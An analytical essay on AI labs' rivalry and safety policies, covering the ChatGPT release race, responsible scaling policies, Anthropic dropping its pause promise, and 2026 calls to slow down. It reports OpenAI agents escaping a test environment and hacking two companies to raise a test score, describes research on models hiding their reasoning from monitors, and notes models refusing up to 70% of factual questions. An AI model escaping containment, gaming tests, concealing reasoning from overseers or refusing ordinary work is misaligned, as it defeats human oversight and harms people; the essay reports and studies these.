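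Carlsmith's post contains much of the case against his new employer. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future. He says that Anthropic might cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thinks that in a wiser world, governments would not let Anthropic or its competitors try.

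He went anyway because he expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. He thinks it is unusually likely to do things that only a leading lab can do well, such as showing that a model is dangerous, setting a good example and supporting the right regulations. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. However, he admits this comparison may mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing other things, some perhaps more useful. He is also wary of any argument that depends on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

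Even if Anthropic does more harm than good overall, Carlsmith does not think it follows that nobody should work there, because one person's work can still help. One reader found this incredible and said Carlsmith's post fully justified not taking the job. The reader thought Carlsmith should campaign for an international treaty to restrain all the labs. Carlsmith supports such restraint but does not want to bet everything on it, and he thinks people inside a lab can help bring it about.

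He took concerns like Williams's seriously. Before he joined, he and Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI in general and would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value. He considers the concentration of safety researchers at one company a real problem, and admits that he is making it worse.

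These ties have not stopped Carlsmith from saying alarming things in public, but he also wrote that he would not feel bound to speak up every time Anthropic did something he disagreed with. That attitude is normal for an employee, but it would harm the safety community if enough of its best-informed members adopted it. A person can favour stopping the race, say so once in a long essay, and then spend five years improving one competitor's product, so Williams's claim is more convincing as a description of how people spend their time than of what they believe.

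### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised a public attack on Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

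Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The signatures from inside the safety community are better evidence of its relationship with Anthropic. Max Tegmark, Soares and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI before joining DeepMind, all signed.

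Guillaume Verdon also signed the statement. He founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he is unlikely to have objected to Anthropic's speed. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. The range of signers makes the statement striking, but it also makes it hard to say what Anthropic would have to do to satisfy them, because some want it to slow down and others want it to stop asking for rules.

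Rivals may also have something to gain from Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Hendrycks has advised Musk's company xAI, and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, signed the statement. Neither fact makes its charges false. Its main charge is that Anthropic's conduct does not match its branding, and much of this can be checked against the public record. In February Anthropic did drop its promise to pause on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough, and it did try to weaken SB 1047. But the statement leaves out SB 53 and other decisions that cost the company money, so it is one-sided.

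The statement counts against the strongest version of Williams's argument, that financial and social ties made opposition impossible, because Soares and Irving signed it. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco office on the day of the share sale. But the ties may have delayed this break. Public opposition on this scale came only after Anthropic had been at or near the frontier for more than two years and was worth over a trillion dollars.

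Anthropic answered its critics by restating its strategy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. Amodei had given Calvin a fuller answer a few weeks earlier, writing that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. He listed steps that he said had hurt the company badly, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model, a clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that the harm to the company was substantial, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases.

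Nate Soares, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), argues that such sacrifices are not enough. He is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He points to a September interview in which the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". In its share prospectus, filed by late October, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

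## The release of ChatGPT in November 2022

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic and Google each had a chatbot that they chose not to release. OpenAI released ChatGPT free to the public on 30 November 2022, and by the following March all three companies had chatbots on the market. The months of waiting at first seem to support the softening claim. But they ended when a rumour about one safety-minded lab apparently hurried another into a launch, which supports the seeding claim.

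### The unreleased chatbots

Google had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, built Meena as a side project, and Google described it in a 2020 research paper. His team wanted to release a limited version to the public, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Fox Business, executives refused because Meena did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness.

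Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai played recordings of it answering questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had become convinced that LaMDA was sentient, says Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, has also said that Google nearly launched first, and that LaMDA "was ChatGPT before ChatGPT" (ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*).

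Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. That summer, when the company had about 50 employees, Dario Amodei decided to keep testing Claude internally, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*.

OpenAI had the strongest model of the three. It showed GPT-4 to its board that summer, and Altman demonstrated it to Bill Gates over dinner on 24 August. Some of its staff were building a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. The company considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Reuters reported these plans in a June 2026 investigation that Inside Retail reprinted.

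Some companies had already released chatbots to the public. Meta had released BlenderBot, which flopped, and a science model called Galactica, which it withdrew after three days. De Freitas and Shazeer had left Google in late 2021, frustrated that it would not release their work, and their start-up, Character, released a role-playing chatbot to the public in 2022. Google's caution had therefore helped create a competitor. Amodei had left OpenAI for nearly the opposite reason, but his departure also added a company to the race.

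### Why Google and Anthropic waited

Google's reasons for holding back came up in court in October 2023, during the US Justice Department's lawsuit accusing it of monopolising online search. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran the search business, testified that releasing the technology had not yet seemed responsible "because of concerns about factuality and toxicity". The government's lawyers argued that Google had held back to protect its monopoly, and pointed to how fast it moved once it faced competition from Microsoft and OpenAI (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*).

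CNBC reported that after ChatGPT's launch, Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and had to move "more conservatively than a small startup".

A chatbot that invents facts harms both its users and its maker's reputation, so concern for one is hard to separate from concern for the other, but the timing of Google's change of course fits commercial caution better than concern for users. LaMDA did not become more accurate when ChatGPT appeared, so if Google had been waiting mainly to protect people from false answers, it had no new reason to stop. It did have a new commercial reason, since its search users might now leave. Google also learned that the risk to its reputation was smaller than it had feared. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Demis Hassabis admitted to Mallaby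 that the public tolerated made-up answers far better than Google had expected.

Google's safety concerns also owed little to the safety community. Executives remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and a bitter dispute in 2020 with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had written about the risks of language models. Both episodes concerned bias and offensive output, and hardly anyone involved was worried about extinction. Google would probably have been nearly as cautious if the safety community had never existed, so its restraint is weak evidence for the softening claim.

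Anthropic's explanation holds up better. Amodei said in a February 2026 podcast that the company feared releasing Claude "would kick off an arms race", according to NDTV. That worry went away once another company started the race. He thought that by waiting, the world had "gained a few months" and Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. In 2024 he had been less sure, telling Perrigo that waiting was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

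Anthropic first gave this explanation publicly in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), when having waited made the company look good. But when Gwern Branwen spoke with Amodei in October 2022, Branwen already understood that Anthropic would let others go first. The company may also have had practical reasons to wait. ChatGPT soon probably cost OpenAI millions of dollars a week to run and kept crashing under the load, so a start-up with 50 people might have struggled to handle similar demand.

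### Altman's email of 1 October 2022

OpenAI's leaders were thinking about competitors well before the rumour about Anthropic. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does" (Stability AI made Stable Diffusion). Altman thought this would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage.

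An investor will pay less for a start-up whose main asset is a model that OpenAI gives away. Fewer labs might mean less racing, which is a possible safety argument for giving the model away, but Altman did not make it in the passage. In 2015 he had publicly argued for many AIs, but he was now proposing to give a model away partly to reduce the number of companies making them.

Other messages from that year, collected in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, show that he was not alone. Ilya Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source plans did not go far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, saw openness as a way of keeping OpenAI's lead and "reducing competition". Sutskever also felt betrayed by Reid Hoffman, an early backer and board member who had co-founded a rival lab, Inflection. Altman thought OpenAI could now ask new investors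 for a soft promise not to fund competitors, and Greg Brockman planned to raise this with one of them the next day.

Murati did write that it would not be "in line at all with my motivations" for OpenAI to do everything it could to get a model out in a couple of weeks because it had heard that Stability was about to release a similar one. OpenAI did not rush out an open language model, but that November it rushed out a chatbot in almost exactly the way she had described.

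### The rumour about Anthropic

According to Mallaby, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch its own chatbot. Karen Hao gives much the same account in *Empire of AI* (2025) and adds that Anthropic had no release planned.

*How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 *New York Times* article reprinted by Khaleej Times, is the earliest detailed report. It says OpenAI's executives feared that rival companies, which it does not name, would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready. They also hoped that users' reactions to an older model would help them improve the new one. In mid-November they told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, and it came out 13 days later.

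Four people told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's project had spurred Altman to act, and one recalled the sudden order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". By this account, OpenAI had heard only that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which was true. The belief that Anthropic was close to launching it was false, and may have come partly from OpenAI's own leaders.

Willison's *26 posts tagged “sam-altman”* quotes a different explanation, which *Forbes* published in February 2023. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised tools, but changed its mind when those tools failed to catch on inside the company and Stable Diffusion was causing a boom in AI. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman said of the chatbot. This could explain why OpenAI had a finished product ready, but not why it set a two-week deadline. The people who mention Anthropic are anonymous,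 and Brockman had little reason to volunteer that a competitor had frightened the company. The rumour was probably the immediate cause, and the wish for feedback made the decision easier.

OpenAI clearly released ChatGPT faster because a rival might get there first. It is harder to establish whether it also took less care. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was an improved version of a two-year-old model, and OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for further testing. But Altman did not tell the board before the launch. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed him a year later, testified that this was one of their reasons. According to an *Atlantic* article quoted in Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Helen Toner, another director, later co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying Claude and contrasted this with ChatGPT's release.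 The paper reportedly angered Altman.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected to start a race. Employees ran a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

### Google's "code red"

Google declared a "code red" in December and began fast-tracking its AI products. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google said it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it was not perfect. Both companies' demonstrations contained factual errors.

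Google's Bard opened to the public in March, the same month as GPT-4 and Claude. Baidu, the Chinese search company, was preparing a chatbot for that month too, and Microsoft had agreed to put $10 billion into OpenAI. Some Google staff were uneasy that the company had lowered its standards for releasing products. Google also made researchers go through repeated reviews before publishing work on language models, and some left over the restrictions (*Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*). The secrecy may have slowed competitors a little, but it also made Google's work harder for outsiders to check.

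Sarah Myers West runs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group more concerned with present harms than with future catastrophe. In the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, she called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood them.

In Mallaby's book, Hassabis says five months after the launch that "This is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft have "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". In interviews about the book, Mallaby has dated a similar remark to the week ChatGPT went viral. Hassabis may have said it more than once, but the mention of Microsoft suits the later date, when Bing had entered the competition. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 and put Hassabis, who had once hoped for a single careful team, in charge of catching up. He has since told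 Mallaby that he is succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward.

### Fragile restraint, or a rival from the same circle?

On one reading, informal restraint worked until a close rival seemed ready to abandon it. Anthropic gave up a valuable head start, and OpenAI was content to keep its assistant private until March. In a podcast that Rosa Del Mar (2026) summarises, Mallaby said that DeepMind was also reluctant to release chatbots, and that OpenAI's rivals thought its launch was opportunistic and unfair. People do not usually call a product launch unfair unless they believe it broke an understanding. But nobody had written the understanding down, and OpenAI may not have known it was party to one.

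Amodei has compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. OpenAI's position looks slightly different, because it was willing to wait as long as it thought nobody else would launch first. If both sides prefer to wait together, accurate information may be enough to keep them waiting, and a false rumour can be enough to make one of them launch. If Amodei had truthfully told Altman that he had no launch planned, OpenAI might have delayed ChatGPT by months. But Altman might not have believed him, because Amodei had walked out of OpenAI two years earlier.

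On the other reading, the rumour could frighten OpenAI only because Amodei's group had left and founded a rival. OpenAI's leaders knew how capable these people were, since they had built GPT-3 there. As a rough estimate, OpenAI might have launched its assistant in March 2023 if Anthropic had not existed, between three and four months later than the actual launch at the end of November. If Anthropic had released Claude in August, the boom might have begun about seven months earlier than it would have without Anthropic. Amodei's restraint would then have reversed only about half of the speed-up that his company's existence made possible.

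This assumes that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT, and that no other company would have launched a successful chatbot before March. It also counts the months until a popular product, not until AGI, and Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI as a whole. The earlier launch also had some advantages, because ChatGPT alerted regulators to the technology and people got used to a weaker model before GPT-4 was released.

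Other companies might have alarmed OpenAI as much. Stability and Character had few ties to the safety community. Inflection had more, because Suleyman co-founded it and Hoffman, another founder, had attended DeepMind's safety meeting at SpaceX in 2015. But OpenAI had already heard that Stability was about to release a competing model, and had not rushed out one of its own in response. The comparison is imperfect, because giving a model away is a bigger step than putting a chatbot online. Still, news of Anthropic led OpenAI to set a two-week deadline. The split probably brought ChatGPT's release forward, by a few weeks if another competitor would soon have alarmed Altman as much, and by nearly four months if none would have.

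## Safety policies that spread from one lab to another

The restraint that kept chatbots private in 2022 was informal, but the labs have also made written promises, some adopted from one another. These promises are the best evidence for the softening claim.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The oldest of these policies is in the charter OpenAI published in April 2018. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

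If OpenAI kept this promise, it would undo much of the harm of starting a second lab. A careful leader would regain its long lead, and get OpenAI's help, just when it needed time for testing. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. The rival would also have to be ahead, so if it and OpenAI were each a year from AGI, the clause would not clearly require OpenAI to do anything. The charter also requires OpenAI to be at the cutting edge, and OpenAI never has to step aside while it leads.

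OpenAI is not known to have ever applied the clause. In early 2023, within three months of releasing ChatGPT, it cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. It probably came closest to applying it in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger. But they were mainly looking for someone to run OpenAI, and the talks ended without an agreement.

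*OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention its charter's promise to step aside for a safety-conscious project. Instead, OpenAI says it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company has not formally withdrawn the promise. But OpenAI has not behaved as if it might one day assist Anthropic, the obvious candidate for such a project. When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its models, the government cut it off, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon to fill the gap.

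### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a set of rules a lab publishes for itself, covering which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The rules depend on what the lab's own models can do, so the lab can apply them without judging its rivals or waiting for AGI.

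One of the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns biological and chemical weapons, and it works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI defines a dangerous capability. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background, and the help has to go beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide.
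2. It tests its models for signs of that capability, during development and before release.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and security controls while developing it. An internal group recommends what is needed, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.
4. A second threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without human help. OpenAI had not specified adequate safeguards for such a model, and said that it would halt further development until it had.

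The second step has turned out to be the hardest. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing a quick test does not show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

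### How the policies spread

The idea of responsible scaling policies came from people with ties to more than one lab. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he developed and pitched it in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits much of the content to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. While Karnofsky was promoting the policies, he disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that his marriage gave him a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

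Other companies followed over the next eight months:

- On 27 October 2023 six companies published accounts of their safety policies, days before an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. They were Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* says they did so at the request of the British technology secretary.
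- In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework.
- On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit. The text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also says that they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

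Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own, though Google DeepMind took longer than that suggests. By March 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had such a framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

OpenAI has been open about learning from its competitors. In 2025 it noted that two of the internal reports it was introducing were similar to ones in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Meta has few ties to the safety community, so by then ideas for safety policies were also coming from outside that community.

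Government pressure explains why so many companies committed to safety policies better than friendship does. Samsung, IBM and the Chinese company Zhipu signed at Seoul, and none of them belongs to the circle around Karnofsky and Christiano. Neither does Meta, which published its framework in early 2025, shortly before the Seoul deadline. Even xAI signed. But signing takes little effort and does not show that a company tests its models carefully.

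The British government seems to have got much of its idea for company safety policies from the safety community. In October 2023 it recommended "responsible capability scaling", under which a company says in advance what would make it slow down or pause, and noted that several companies were already doing something similar. The safety community therefore probably supplied the design and the first example, and governments then persuaded other companies to follow. Without the community, governments might still have asked for safety policies after ChatGPT, but those policies would probably have focused less on models that help make weapons or escape human control.

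### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, and that nearly all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

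Competitors rarely help each other find faults and then publish them. But the models were already on sale, so the tests did not delay their release or require either company to reveal its plans. The goodwill also had limits. That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said OpenAI could still use the model for safety tests.

In a joint paper in July 2025, around 40 researchers, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked for something that might require bigger sacrifices from the labs. Shane Legg and Geoffrey Irving were among them. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can check it for plans to cheat or cause harm. The researchers warned that developers could easily lose this ability. A lab might find it more efficient to let a model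 reason in numbers that nobody can read, or might train it in a way that teaches it to write innocent-looking reasoning. They asked developers to measure how well they can monitor each model's reasoning and to consider the result when making decisions about training and release.

A lab that keeps its models' reasoning readable could be at a disadvantage if rivals find a faster way, so a shared norm would help. The paper did not bind anyone, but OpenAI still relied on readable reasoning a year later, when it began monitoring all agentic use of its new Astra model.

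### What the labs did differently

The clearest change in behaviour came in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards called ASL-3. It did so because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models would not help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

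Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic that January to work on the policy, thinks the company would not have made these safeguards so hard to evade without such a policy. Staff in many departments had to cooperate, and most had other priorities. They had to build the classifiers into the product, keep them cheap to run, respond to customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that other companies selling Claude used the same protections. Because of the policy, they all knew this was an official goal, and a senior member of staff was responsible for seeing it through.

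Karnofsky helped invent these policies, so he has a reason to think well of them, but he is unsure whether the classifiers against biological weapons were worth the effort. He also worries that the policy made Anthropic focus on preventing theft of its models and neglect more ordinary security. Anthropic says that some other companies now use similar classifiers, which is some evidence that safeguards have spread as well as written policies.

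Safety policies faced a stricter test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. It published the announcement the day after reaching its conclusion.

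OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was certain and for telling the public quickly. But the 2025 version of its framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls and said development would continue safely. This met the 2025 rule only if the new controls were adequate for a Critical model. By November, OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

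There is less evidence that these policies have delayed the release of a finished model for long. Amodei cites the delay to Mythos, but a company may delay a model for several reasons at once. Anthropic also says it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. The policies have clearly led labs to do useful work that was within their means, but no lab has yet given up its place in the race because of them.

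### Relaxing when rivals do

The policies have always left room for a lab to continue even when its work is no longer safe. In 2023 METR warned that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and suggested an exception. A lab that had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation, might continue if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

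Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace how this exception widened. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

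OpenAI added its own version in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

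Each of these exceptions is reasonable on its own, since a lab that stops while a careless rival continues may only give away its lead. But together they could be dangerous. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model with almost no protection. A second lowers its safeguards to slightly above that level, and a third cites both and does the same. The second and third can truthfully say they are more careful than the first, even though its safeguards now determine how low theirs can go.

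### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise not to train or deploy models unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. It says that if one paused while others went ahead, the least protected developers "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Scott Alexander had raised much the same objection to OpenAI in 2015, but he was arguing against helping careless developers, while Anthropic wanted to keep up with them. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

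Anthropic had other reasons too. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would alert governments and other companies, but the test results were ambiguous and persuaded no one. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. And one company might be unable to reach the next levels of protection alone. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

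Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. The company's leaders thought its models might well cross the next important thresholds within two years. If staff announced that a model had crossed one, the policy would have required a very costly pause, so they had a strong incentive to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. This is one of the better arguments for the change, because a safety test is not much use if the people running it have too much to lose from a bad result.

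Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments. It will still delay a very powerful model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead.
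- Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then wait until it is at least as careful as they are.

Neither situation looks likely. Anthropic and OpenAI were about level by November 2026, and a single careless company would rule out the second. Anthropic also promised to try to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs no more, which could help good practices spread, but it did not promise to delay anything to do so.

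The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. They let companies change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic explained at length. But the strongest of the commitments was the one against developing a model whose risks a company cannot control.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled asking Anthropic's staff about the assurances that the company would not push the frontier forward. Nearly all of them replied that the scaling policy, unlike any vague promise of that kind, was an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

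Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that he never wanted careful companies to pause alone, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not have followed. That is reasonable advice for Anthropic in 2026, but people who joined, praised or defended the company partly because of the promise cannot take that support back.

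The change may also spread to other labs. If they copy Anthropic because they respect its judgement on safety, they may also copy it when it loosens its policies. Karnofsky hopes other companies will make similar revisions, since he does not believe such a policy would make any frontier lab slow down significantly on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Williams and Freund worry that other labs will use Anthropic's example to weaken their commitments without publishing more about their risks.

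### Did the policies take the place of laws?

Some critics thought voluntary policies would do harm even if the labs followed them, because politicians might conclude that the companies had the problem under control. After readers raised this worry, METR reworded its introduction in October 2023 to say that it does not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation.

Christiano responded to this criticism in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He agreed that voluntary action was not enough, because some companies would refuse and nobody would properly oversee the rest. But he expected the policies to make good laws easier to pass, because legislators could see which precautions worked and the public could debate a specific plan. He said he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. In his experience, people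 mostly discussed the policies where the likely alternative was to do less.

He also thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold. A global, enforced pause that included computer hardware would reduce it further, but he considered that politically difficult. He conceded that if private companies still created a 1% risk of extinction, people could fairly object to calling this "responsible". A commenter replied that companies would lobby to turn their own inadequate frameworks into law, and would appear safe while they kept scaling.

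Both have turned out to be partly right. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's policy and the policies that imitated it helped to shape those rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. But Karnofsky admits that no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause in particular circumstances, and a company that must publish a safety policy still has much control over its contents.

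It is hard to find a strong law that failed because politicians trusted these policies. California's SB 1047 passed the legislature a year after Anthropic published the first such policy, and the governor vetoed it after heavy lobbying by the industry. Anthropic mostly blames the slow progress since then on a political climate hostile to regulation. Williams and Freund accept that the climate is difficult but argue that if no company can safely pause alone, Anthropic should be campaigning much harder for rules that bind every company.

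## The 2026 calls from inside the labs to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later more than a thousand employees of competing labs signed a statement about slowing AI down. The labs had already copied one another's safety policies, mostly with sacrifices they could bear. They could lose far more by slowing down, so the months after the hack are a harder test of whether ties between labs restrain them.

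### Pacing the Frontier

The statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask any lab to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thought "pace" was a strong choice, and that "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

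*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list made that day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The table compares the four largest groups with staff numbers that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn the same day, which Mowshowitz reproduces.

| Company | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
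| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 10,219 (Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | not counted | – |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and about five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. The gap with DeepMind is probably wider, because some of Google's signatories worked in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. Anthropic also has the closest ties to the safety community, which is consistent with those ties making staff more likely to sign. But the organisers may have reached more people there. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten staff had not signed.

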